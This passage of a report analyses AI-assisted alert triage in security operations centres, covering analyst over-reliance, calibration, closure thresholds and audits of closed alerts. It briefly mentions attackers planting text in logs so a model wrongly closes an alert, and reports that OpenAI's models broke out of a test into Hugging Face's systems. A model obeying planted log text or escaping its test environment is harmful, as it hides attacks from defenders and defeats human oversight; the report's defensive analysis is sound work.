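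The earlier study of the assistant did measure manual work, but on only eight tickets and with the assistant's two builders doing the triage. They triaged each ticket twice, once with the assistant and once without it. Total time was 105 minutes without the assistant and 68 with it, a 36% reduction. A second attempt at a ticket is usually faster, but the builders alternated the order. First attempts alone averaged 15.9 minutes without the assistant and 10.0 with it. This supports the analysts' estimates, although the builders knew the tool unusually well.

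### Does reuse show checking or over-reliance?

Reusing a report is not the same as accepting its verdict. The analysts kept the assistant's verdict in 72 of the 108 cases (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). The published counts imply this breakdown of the verdicts:

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
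| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Banstola and colleagues see little sign that analysts relied too much on the assistant, and some of their evidence supports this. Analysts added at least one screenshot of their own to 51 reports, so they often consulted a source themselves. In the earlier study, the assistant classified a web request as malicious because it matched a signature for the database command "REVERSE". The analyst told it to inspect the request, which was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name.

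The seven outright disagreements also show that analysts didn't accept every verdict. Five were about how much an internet address's clean reputation should count against a malicious signature. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. The researchers consider these judgement calls, and only one of the seven was a clear mistake by the assistant.

But in all seven, the assistant's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Analysts never overturned a "benign" verdict, although wrong "benign" verdicts are the ones that cause missed attacks. All 38 benign verdicts may have been correct, but the table would look the same if some were wrong and the analysts accepted them without checking. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when a person and an AI system agree, we can't tell from the agreement whether the person relied on the system or reached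 the same conclusion independently.

The conditions also favoured careful use. The analysts had at least six months' experience, chose which tickets to give the assistant, and used it at their own risk because the SOC had not officially approved it. Analysts may check less once management has approved a tool and expects them to use it.

### Verdict first or decision first

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts saw the agent's verdict before they decided, and nearly half accepted a wrong clearance. The alternative is to have analysts record their own decision before they see the AI's verdict. This gives them a reason to examine the evidence, and it also allows the SOC to measure over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* defines four outcomes for cases where the first decision and the AI's verdict differ:

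| Analyst's first decision | AI's verdict | Analyst keeps the first decision | Analyst switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Liu and Gao cite research in which deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, but Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) warn in *ContextBuddy* that delaying the advice can lead to under-reliance, especially among experienced analysts who distrust the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Analysts also save less time if they have to reach their own verdict on every alert. A SOC could limit the lost time by hiding the AI's verdict on only a random sample of alerts until analysts have decided.

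Another option is a tool that never shows a verdict. ContextBuddy instead suggests which kinds of records to examine and presents evidence for and against each possible type of event. In a study of 13 people who were not security analysts, it improved accuracy by 21.1% and reduced the time per alert by 24%. The tool gave participants several kinds of help at once, so the result doesn't show that leaving out the verdict caused the improvement. It also learned from simulated analysts which records to suggest, so its suggestions may suit real analysts less well.

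An AI system can also break a decision into smaller questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers helped people on the 46 items the model got right but gave no meaningful benefit on the 76 it got wrong. People who answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern. For the tunnel alert, an analyst could answer "Who owns this device?" and "Which program opened the connection?" before seeing the AI's verdict.

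Breaking a decision into smaller steps can introduce new errors. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that showing people an AI system's intermediate steps could help when the task was difficult and the advice was misleading. But people who made a mistake in one of the steps sometimes rejected correct advice as a result.

### What explanations do

Liu and Gao review earlier evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. This fits the university's experience, where analysts became more willing to use the assistant after it began attaching screenshots they could check quickly.

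Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
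| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar, with written reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants were fastest with the written reasons, but novices tended to trust them too much. The last two types of explanation led to significantly higher accuracy than the first two, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Surprisingly, the most accurate type combines the two least accurate ones. Rajhans suggests that people benefit from choosing how much detail to see.

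The study can't show whether any of these explanations is better than none, because every participant received one with every alert. The results also don't separate correct recommendations from wrong ones, so an explanation that makes people accept every recommendation would score well as long as most were right. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such design choices affect analysts' decisions to escalate. A SOC choosing between designs should therefore compare how many wrongly cleared attacks its analysts catch with each one.

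## Deciding which alerts the system may close

Evidence checks reduce wrong verdicts but don't eliminate them. A SOC therefore has to decide how much risk of a missed attack it will accept to save an analyst's time, and for which alerts.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that an alert is attack-related, R the cost of a review, and M the average cost of a missed attack. Closing the alert without review costs p × M on average, and reviewing it costs R. Automatic closure is cheaper only if:

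p × M < R, which means p < R / M

Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10 and a missed attack costs $10,000 on average. The system may then close an alert only if the chance of an attack is below 0.1%, which requires a confidence above 0.999 that the alert is harmless. Even an accurate confidence of 0.9 is far too low, because it leaves a 10% chance of an attack, and closing the alert would save $10 but cost $1,000 on average. A confidence of 0.9 would be enough only if a missed attack cost less than ten reviews.

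The formula assumes that a review always catches the attack. If analysts catch 79% of attacks, as in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise, the threshold rises slightly, to R / (0.79 × M), or 0.13%. Uncertainty about M matters much more, because a SOC's estimate of a missed attack's cost could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

An overloaded SOC can't review every alert above the threshold, so it should start with the riskiest. It should leave the rest open and count them as uninvestigated, because closing them would only hide the shortage of analysts.

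The threshold applies to the risk of each alert rather than the average risk. In the worked example of 10,000 alerts, ten of the 9,415 closed alerts were attack-related, an average risk of 0.106%. If 415 of those alerts had a risk of 2.2% and the other 9,000 a risk of 0.01%, the SOC should review the 415 and close the 9,000. It would then miss about one attack-related alert instead of ten, provided its analysts caught those among the 415. This requires a reliable risk estimate for each alert.

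### Testing a system's stated confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Of all the alerts to which it gives a 2% risk, about 2% should turn out to be attack-related. To test this, a SOC groups labelled alerts by stated risk and counts the attacks in each group, as in this invented example:

| Stated risk of an attack | Alerts | Attack-related | Observed risk |
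|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2,500 | 15 | 0.6% |
| 1% to 10% | 1,200 | 23 | 1.9% |
| Above 10% | 300 | 50 | 16.7% |

This system is well calibrated except in the first group, which contains the alerts it would close. Their risk is at least twice what the system predicts. A reliability diagram, the usual chart for checking calibration, plots observed against predicted risk on a scale from 0 to 100%, where an error of 0.1 percentage points is too small to see. Confirming that a group's risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled alerts with no attacks among them.

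Two common methods can correct a miscalibrated score. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls as the score rises. The SOC should fit the curve on older alerts and test it on newer ones.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a system is calibrated on a test set in which 18% of alerts are attack-related, and it estimates a 1% chance that a given alert is attack-related. In a queue where only 1% of alerts are attack-related, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.05%. The system would be too cautious in that queue, but a system calibrated on a quiet month would be too quick to close alerts during a wave of attacks.

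Language models can state how confident they are in an answer, but that number may be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), Jérémy Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The commercial models he tested scored 0.25 and 0.18. Small models he had trained stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because every training example contained that number. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but he did not test this.

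### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A January 2026 study, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested how much the threshold matters. Two conventional classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, estimated the probability that each record in a public network dataset was an attack. Fixed rules took the place of analysts. The cost column counts each missed attack as 10 and each false escalation as 1:

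| Classifier | Rule for escalating | Attacks missed | False escalations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw probability of at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw probability of at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated probability of at least 9.09% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw probability of at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
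| Random forest | Raw probability of at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated probability of at least 9.09% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The 9.09% comes from 1 / (1 + 10). It differs slightly from R / M because this study includes the review cost only for harmless alerts, whereas a SOC also pays to review real attacks. At a ratio of 1 to 1,000, the two formulas give almost the same threshold.

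The last rule cut costs by 83% for the logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with the 50% rule. But it changed both the calibration and the threshold, and a lower threshold reduces misses even with raw probabilities, so the study can't show how much calibration contributed. The study also added a safety rule to escalate any alert with a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, but it had no effect because all such alerts were above the 9.09% threshold and already being escalated.

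The study attributes the poor results at 70% to analysts trusting raw confidence too much, but no analysts took part. The researchers designed an experiment with 40 people but left running it for future work. The results illustrate well why costs should determine the threshold, but they are not evidence of how analysts respond to a confidence score.

### Microsoft's case for automatic closure

In Microsoft's phishing trial, nearly half of the assisted analysts missed a malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. Bono cites this as a reason for automatically closing emails that the agent clears. He argues that analysts usually agree with a "not malicious" verdict anyway, so having them read these emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

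In the trial, 83% of the analysts who worked without the agent caught these emails. If seeing the agent's verdict makes the analysts' review less effective, a SOC can instead keep the review and hide the verdict.

In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, an agent with 80% precision and recall clears 880, including 24 malicious ones. Each cleared email therefore has a 2.7% chance of being malicious, which is 27 times the 0.1% threshold. Analysts who read all 880 without seeing the agent's verdict would catch about 20 of the 24, or one for every 44 emails they read. Reading all 880 would take about 35 hours at the control group's speed. The analysts would also wrongly judge about 300 harmless emails to be malicious, which is a serious drawback and supports Bono's position.

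If we ignore those false alarms, the review is worthwhile when a missed phishing email costs more than 44 reviews. Bono doesn't estimate the cost of a missed email, so his results can't show that automatic closure is the best balance.

If the SOC hides verdicts only on emails the system has cleared, analysts will know that any email without a verdict was cleared. The SOC would also have to hide the verdicts on some flagged emails.

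### The recall that automatic closure needs

The trial's error rates also show how good an agent has to be before automatic closure misses no more attacks than unassisted analysts do. Let r be the agent's recall. With automatic closure, the SOC misses every malicious email that the agent clears, plus the 12% of correct flags that analysts reject:

(1 − r) + 12% × r

Unassisted analysts, as in the earlier break-even calculation, miss:

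18% × r + 17% × (1 − r)

The two are equal when r = 83/89, or about 93%. The table gives the misses per 100 malicious emails for these two arrangements and for two kinds of review:

| Agent's recall | Automatic closure | Analysts read everything and see all verdicts | Analysts read everything, but cleared emails show no verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29.6 | 18.8 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
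| 90% | 20.8 | 15.4 | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| 95% | 16.4 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |

Having analysts review cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict works best unless the agent is perfect. No one in the trial worked this way, so this column assumes that analysts would judge cleared emails as well as the control group did.

The 93% break-even recall is uncertain. It falls to 90% if the control group's recall was 79%, as in the trial's main results. It also depends on the six-point gain on correctly flagged emails, which is uncertain. Without that gain, automatic closure would need an agent that never missed anything. Microsoft estimates the agent's recall at about 80%, which is too low in either case, although newer versions may do better.

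Automatic closure looks better when analysts can't read every email. A team with time to read only half of its emails, chosen at random, catches about 41% of the malicious ones. An agent with 47% recall would match that. But the team would get the same benefit if the agent only sorted the queue, and the SOC would not have to close any email unread.

### Canale's simulation

Canale simulated a company of 200 people with 35 sources of logs, 26 types of attack, and harmless activity that resembled the attacks. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the underlying events, and the system closed the alert if the model labelled it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

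One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale counted an attack as erased only if none of its alerts stayed open. The detection software had found 39 attacks before the model saw anything:

| Arrangement | False positives per day | Attacks erased, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with stricter limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |
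| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |

The two models without stricter limits removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also erased 31–44% of the attacks.

The stricter limits allowed closure only if the model's reported confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. The published rates imply that the system still closed 17 alerts that showed evidence of an attack and 38 false positives. Attack-related alerts therefore made up 31% of these closures, although the model's reported confidence implied a risk of at most 10% for each. Such alerts were unusually common in this test. If they made up 1% of all alerts, the same error rates would mean that about 0.37% of closed alerts were attack-related, still nearly four times the 0.1% threshold.

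Canale then designed a system that applies a fixed policy first. The policy sends rare and severe signals, and any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9, straight to analysts. The model may close any other alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's answer, leaving 25 that the model could wrongly dismiss. Gemini 4 dismissed none of them and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods that Canale generated after settling the design, it dismissed four attacks.

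Zero out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%. The model also closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. Those attacks reached analysts only because each had another alert that stayed open. An attack that raises only one alert, as one of the three at the supercomputing centre did, would not reach analysts if the model closed that alert.

The limits on closing alerts account for only part of the improvement. Without them, the model would have erased four more attacks across the first three periods. Better detection made a larger difference. In one of those periods, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler detection software and 67% with the improved version, with the same number of false positives. A limit on stated confidence was useless for the small models that always stated 0.9, one of which erased 15 of the 25 attacks.

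The simulated company had about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size, and its logs were unusually complete. The detection software found only 14 of the 81 attacks whose types Canale had not used to tune the software's rules, so most of those attacks never reached the model. An attacker can also write text into the logs, such as a file name, that causes a model to wrongly close an alert.

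### Official guidance

Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% of respondents used AI to investigate alerts autonomously. An analyst presumably still makes the final decision in some of those investigations, so fewer SOCs may let AI close alerts automatically.

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Those people should classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. When a case is uncertain, the agent should by default stop and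 pass it to a person.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) is more specific about SOCs. It describes an organisation that gradually comes to trust an AI platform to suppress false positives, but it doesn't explain how the organisation would notice if the platform suppressed a real attack. It recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible" and testing tools with noisy and incomplete data. It also suggests asking vendors how they prevent automation bias and what their product does when a data source fails.

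Neither guide sets an acceptable miss rate or specifies whether closing an alert is low-risk. Closing an alert about a real attack may have severe consequences, although a SOC could argue that the risk is low because an analyst can reopen the alert.

Later advice has been similar. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and keep AI-driven actions reviewable and, where necessary, reversible. It did so in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Turner reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has issued interim advice on human oversight, monitoring and the ability to halt agents quickly, with formal guidance still to come. In the United States, the standards agency NIST took comments on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile until 30 January 2026. According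 to the National Law Review, organisations should name a human owner for an AI system's actions and define who approves AI-assisted defence.

### Limits on what the system may close

A SOC can turn the cost threshold into specific limits, starting with the value of the machine or account in the alert. The costs below are assumptions. The third column gives the highest miss rate that keeps the average risk of closed alerts below the threshold, if 1% of alerts are attack-related and the system closes 95% of the harmless ones:

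| Asset | Cost of a miss, in reviews | Highest acceptable miss rate | Attack-related alerts needed to confirm it, if the system catches all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | 1,000 | 9.4% | About 30 |
| Server with customer data | 10,000 | 0.94% | About 320 |
| Server that controls all of the company's accounts | 100,000 | 0.094% | About 3,200 |

Few SOCs have 3,200 well-labelled attack-related alerts of any kind, let alone from their most important servers. Most therefore can't show that it is safe to close alerts from those servers automatically, so an analyst should review every one.

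The SOC should also grant permission separately for each type of alert. AIDA had a low overall miss rate, but it missed most of the few attack-related alerts that didn't come from web scanning, so the overall rate wouldn't justify letting it close alerts of other types. Benign triggers that recur often and have a cause the SOC can check, such as a scheduled vulnerability scan, are good candidates for automatic closure. Software can confirm the scanner's address and the schedule, so the decision doesn't depend on the language model's judgement.

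The system should not close an alert when logs are missing, as with the student's laptop in the tunnel example, whatever the asset or alert type. If a log source fails across the whole network, the system should stop closing alerts of any type that needs that source. Analysts will then have a longer queue, which the SOC should plan for in advance.

A wrong closure is harder to reverse than it seems because it doesn't prompt a complaint. By contrast, if the system wrongly isolates a laptop from the network, its owner will probably complain within minutes and the SOC can reconnect it. To make closures easier to reverse, the SOC can keep the evidence behind each one and have software reopen the alert if another alert involves the same machine or account.

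Automatic actions against a suspected attack need limits separate from those on closing alerts. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, whereas analysts who reviewed every alert stopped 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity. That error rate may be acceptable for isolating a laptop, but not for shutting down a payment system or deleting files.

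Ordinary software can apply these limits in a fixed order, before it considers the model's verdict:

1. If the alert involves a high-value machine or account, send it to an analyst.
2. If the SOC hasn't approved this type of alert for automatic closure, send it to an analyst.
3. If a required search failed or a required log is missing, send it to an analyst.
4. If the same machine or account has another open alert, send both to the same analyst.
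5. Otherwise, close the alert only if its calibrated risk is below the threshold for that asset.

A SOC can start with no alert types approved for automatic closure, so that the system proposes closures and analysts decide. It can then approve types one at a time, once the system has met the required miss rate on each, and keep checking a sample of the closed alerts. If the vendor changes the underlying model, the SOC should suspend automatic closure until it has repeated the tests.

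## Auditing closed alerts for missed attacks

In a SOC's ordinary reports, a missed attack looks the same as a correct closure. The alert leaves the queue, the time to triage looks good, and nobody reopens the alert unless something else draws attention to the same machine. The Hacker News (2026), in an article based on data from Intezer, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, argues that threats missed because nobody investigated the alerts never surface, so nobody corrects the rules that failed. Wrong closures also stay hidden, so a SOC has to search for them deliberately to improve its detection and triage.

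### Running the system beside analysts

Before a system is allowed to close alerts, it should triage the same live alerts as analysts who cannot see its verdicts. Reviewers should then investigate every alert that either the system or the analysts escalated. Banstola and colleagues tested their assistant less formally. The two researchers who built it used it in their own triage until they felt comfortable relying on its output to close tickets. They offered it to other analysts only after that, and told them to treat its output as support, not as an authoritative judgement.

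In the worked example, closing all 10,000 alerts without reading them would give 94% agreement, so a high agreement rate is not a good reason to end the parallel run.

The run can also provide an estimate of the attacks that both sides missed. Ecologists count animals by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch already have marks. This method, capture–recapture, works for alerts too:

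estimated attack-related alerts = (caught by analysts × caught by the system) / caught by both

The example has 100 attack-related alerts. Suppose the system catches 90 and the analysts catch 79:

| | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 71 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| They find the same alerts hard | 77 | 92 | 92 | 100 |

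The estimate in the second row implies that no attack-related alerts are missing, but eight are. The estimate is therefore a minimum when people and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

UnderDefense (2026), a managed security provider, describes a rollout of 12 to 16 weeks that includes a period of parallel running. That may be too short to measure recall in a SOC with few attacks. If one attack-related alert arrives each week and the system catches all 16 in 16 weeks, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 81% to 100%. Confirming the miss rate suggested earlier for a server with customer data would require about 320 such alerts, which would take about six years to collect.

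### Reviewing random closures

Once the system closes alerts by itself, reviewers should regularly recheck a random sample of them without seeing the system's verdict or reasons. Some escalated alerts should be mixed in, or reviewers will know that the system closed every alert they see. The two-reviewer procedure for reference labels applies here too.

The difficulty is how rare the mistakes are. In the worked example, 10 attack-related alerts lie among 9,415 closed ones. The chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is approximately:

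1 − (1 − n / 9,415)^10

With a sample of 300 closed alerts, the chance of finding at least one missed attack-related alert is 28%. Reviewers would find none nearly three times out of four, even though the system had missed one attack-related alert in ten. Raising the chance to 95% requires a sample of about 2,440.

A sample that finds nothing still sets a limit on how many attacks there could be. If a share p of closures are missed attacks, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n clean reviews, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The table applies it to the example, in which the SOC knows that it caught 90 attack-related alerts:

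| Closures reviewed | Time, at ten minutes each | Chance of finding at least one of the ten | If none found, missed attacks could be as many as | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 hours | 10% | 282 | 24% |
| 300 | 50 hours | 28% | 94 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 167 hours | 67% | 28 | 76% |
| 2,440 | 407 hours | 95% | 12 | 88% |

If reviewers find no attacks in a sample of 300 closed alerts, the system could still be missing half of all attack-related alerts. Even the largest sample, of 2,440 closures, gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers found three attacks in it, the total number missed could be anywhere from about 4 to 30, which puts recall between 75% and 96%.

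Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly flag 5% of harmless alerts, they will flag about 15 in a sample of 300, which on average contains only 0.3 real misses. The SOC should therefore count an alert as a missed attack only after a full investigation.

### Sampling risky groups more heavily

The SOC finds far more missed attacks with the same 300 reviews if it uses most of them on alerts where mistakes are likely. These include alerts that the system closed after its searches returned nothing, alerts on which repeated runs gave different results, and types of alert that the system has rarely seen.

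The division used earlier had 415 riskier closures and 9,000 safer ones. If nine of the ten missed attacks are in the riskier group, reviewing 200 riskier closures and 100 safer ones gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missed attack. On average, reviewers would find about four.

The SOC must then correct for the uneven sampling. Each missed attack found in a group counts as the group's size divided by the number of alerts reviewed, so one found among the riskier closures counts as 415 / 200, or about 2.1 missed attacks. Finding four there and none elsewhere gives an estimate of 8.3. Dividing four by 300 and applying that rate to the whole pile would give 126, which is far too high.

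This design is weakest for the group with few reviews. Finding one missed attack among the 100 safer closures reviewed would put the estimate for the whole group at 90, and finding none would rule out only a rate above 3%, or 270 attacks. A SOC should keep sampling its safer groups and combine several months of results before drawing conclusions about them.

Low-priority alerts belong in the audit sample. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of the confirmed incidents in a collection of 25 million alerts began as low-priority alerts. A SOC that never looks at such alerts would miss all of those incidents.

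### Injecting attacks as a routine check

Sampling closed alerts is inefficient because reviewers have to read hundreds of harmless alerts to find one attack. A SOC can instead inject attacks into its own traffic, as SAIBERSOC does. It then knows where the attacks are and can count how many of the resulting alerts the system escalates.

If the system catches 54 of 60 injected attacks, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 95%. A random sample would need thousands of closed alerts to give an interval that narrow. But the figure applies only to similar attacks. Tsegai and colleagues' system, AIDA, caught 217 of 220 alerts about web scanning and missed all three about scans for other services. A SOC that injected only web scans would have measured a recall of nearly 99% without finding out that AIDA missed the other scans.

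It helps to inject several kinds of attack and report each separately. Suppose the 60 injected attacks consist of 12 kinds, five of each. Six misses spread over six kinds suggest occasional errors. If five of the six misses are of one kind, the system probably can't recognise that kind at all, although overall recall is 90% in both cases.

A few precautions keep the test realistic:

- The injected attacks should involve ordinary machines and accounts, because a system may learn that anything on "test-server-2" is an exercise.
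- At least one person outside the triage team should know the schedule, so that nobody shuts down a real service in response.
- If an attack raises no alert, the SOC should record a failure of detection, not of triage.
- The vendor shouldn't receive the attacks in advance or tune the system on them and then report the score.

*AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports similar advice from the security company Secure.com, which recommends red-team exercises (staged attacks by a friendly team) and reviews of automatically closed low-severity alerts. The company also recommends threat hunting, in which analysts search the logs for attacks without waiting for an alert. Hunting can find attacks that no detection rule covers and that injection therefore can't test.

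### Tracing incidents back to closures

A SOC can use every confirmed incident to check its earlier decisions. It lists the machines, accounts and addresses involved, finds all alerts about them since the attack began, and records what happened to each one. The remedy for a missed alert depends on whether the system closed it, an analyst closed it, or nobody opened it.

In the Prophet Security survey that reported 28% of alerts uninvestigated, 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026). The answers come from memory and don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that many organisations can trace at least some incidents to a missed alert.

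Tracing finds real attacks that nobody thought to inject. It can't provide a miss rate because undiscovered attacks aren't counted. The results also arrive late, so the SOC needs to keep the alert, the system's searches and its reasons for at least as long as an attack might stay hidden.

### What SOCs and managed providers publish

Several providers have described how they audit triage, and two of them use methods from factory inspection. ISO 2859-1 is a standard that specifies how many items to inspect from a batch and how many defects make the batch fail. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the managed provider Expel applied it to human analysts. Expel's analysts triaged about 500 alerts a day, and an inspector reviewed a random 20 against a check sheet, with a limit of four defects. Expel found through these inspections that analysts investigated alerts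 from Amazon's cloud in different ways, so it automated part of that work.

This daily check works well for finding common faults in procedure but poorly for finding missed attacks. If one alert in 940 were a missed attack, as among the closures in the worked example, a day's sample would have a 2% chance of containing one, and a single missed attack wouldn't exceed the limit of four defects. Over a year, however, 20 reviews a day would cover 7,300 alerts, including about eight missed attacks. The yearly count of confirmed misses is therefore much more useful than the daily pass or fail result.

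*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes a version for AI that the managed provider InfoGuard now runs in production. Each week, software selects cases at random, taking a larger share of the critical ones, and reviewers work through a mandatory checklist. The scheme counts overlooked severe incidents separately and sets a very small tolerance for them, so good paperwork elsewhere can't offset them. Inspection becomes stricter when reviewers reject many batches and lighter after a run of good ones.

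The lighter inspection is risky when errors are rare. If the system in the worked example missed 50 attack-related alerts instead of 10, a sample of 300 would still have a 20% chance of containing none of them. A SOC should reduce inspection only for common faults or after tests with injected attacks have confirmed the good result.

Intezer's analysts review a random 5% of alerts each week, according to *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025). The company, which Tevet runs, claims a margin of error below two percentage points. That is plausible for overall accuracy, because reviewing 500 of 10,000 alerts gives a margin of 1.9 points if 95% of verdicts are right. But two percent of 10,000 alerts is 200, twice the number of attack-related alerts in the example, so the margin does not help judge recall.

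None of these three accounts reports how many missed attacks the reviews found. *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025), from the security company Rapid7, gives no recall figure. If 99.93% measures how reliable the system's closures are, it means little without the base rate of malicious alerts. More usefully, Rapid7 lets customers see which inputs led the AI to close an alert, so they can audit closures themselves (Rapid7, 2025).

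PwC, which offers managed security services, puts the usual sample at about 10% of closed tickets. In the worked example, a sample of that size would have a 65% chance of including at least one missed attack. PwC proposes instead that an AI agent review every ticket against the SOC's procedures. Reviewing every ticket can reveal a step that analysts often skip, but an analyst may follow every procedure and still close a real attack. If the reviewing agent has only the evidence in the ticket, it can also repeat the original mistake, as AIDA's challenger and judge did after a search that was too narrow.

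In a survey of 500 security professionals that Rapid7 commissioned from the research firm Omdia, 52% expected regular updates on model performance and accuracy from a provider that uses AI (Rapid7, *AI is Working in the SOC*). A useful update would state how many closed alerts people reviewed without seeing the verdict, how many missed attacks they confirmed, and how many injected attacks of each kind the system caught.

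### Detecting a decline

A system that passed its tests can get worse when the vendor changes the model, someone edits the prompt, a log source fails or attackers change their methods. This may barely change the everyday figures. If recall in the worked example fell from 90% to 50%, escalations would fall only from 585 to 545, a difference that chance alone can easily cause from one set of 10,000 alerts to the next.

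To test a change to the system, the SOC should keep a fixed set of labelled alerts, run the old and new versions on all of them, and count the alerts on which the versions differ. Suppose the old version catches 450 of 500 attack-related alerts and the new one catches 440. If the new version misses 15 that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed, the decline is probably real (p = 0.04). If those numbers are 50 and 40, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.34), but the versions evidently behave very differently, and the SOC should review the 50 newly missed alerts.

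Changes to the prompt or context deserve the same test as a new model. Elastic, a security software company, reports that verdict correctness in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92% when its engineers kept the same model but gave the agents more context, including the investigation guide for each detection rule and the reasons for closing past cases on the same rule. Other changes to context could presumably lower correctness by a similar amount. If analysts closed past cases wrongly, their recorded reasons can also lead the agents to repeat the mistakes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* finds that the field still lacks an auditable way to feed outcomes back into tuning without gradually suppressing more alerts or creating a blind spot that attackers can exploit.

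A fixed set can't reveal a failed log source or a new kind of attack. To detect failed sources, the SOC can track how much data each source sends and how often the system's searches return nothing. To test for new kinds of attack, it has to keep injecting new examples.

A team that injects 60 attacks a month can set a simple alarm for when the system misses 12 or more of them. If recall is steady at 90%, the alarm goes off by chance in about 1.5% of months. If recall drops to 70%, the alarm has about a 97% chance of going off in the first month, but for a drop to 80% the chance is only a little over half. Dropzone AI tracks precision and recall as rolling averages, which show slow trends well but react slowly to a sudden failure. If weekly recall fell from 90% to 50%, a 12-week average would still be 87% after the first week.

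### When the system should lose the right to close

The SOC should decide before the audit which results will suspend automatic closure, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain them away. Not every missed attack can be grounds for suspension, since the cost threshold already accepts some. These results should be:

| Result | What to suspend |
|---|---|
| A confirmed missed attack in a random sample | Closure of that type of alert, until a larger sample shows how common such misses are |
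| A closure that broke one of the SOC's limits, for instance despite a missing log | All automatic closure, because the software that enforces the limits has failed |
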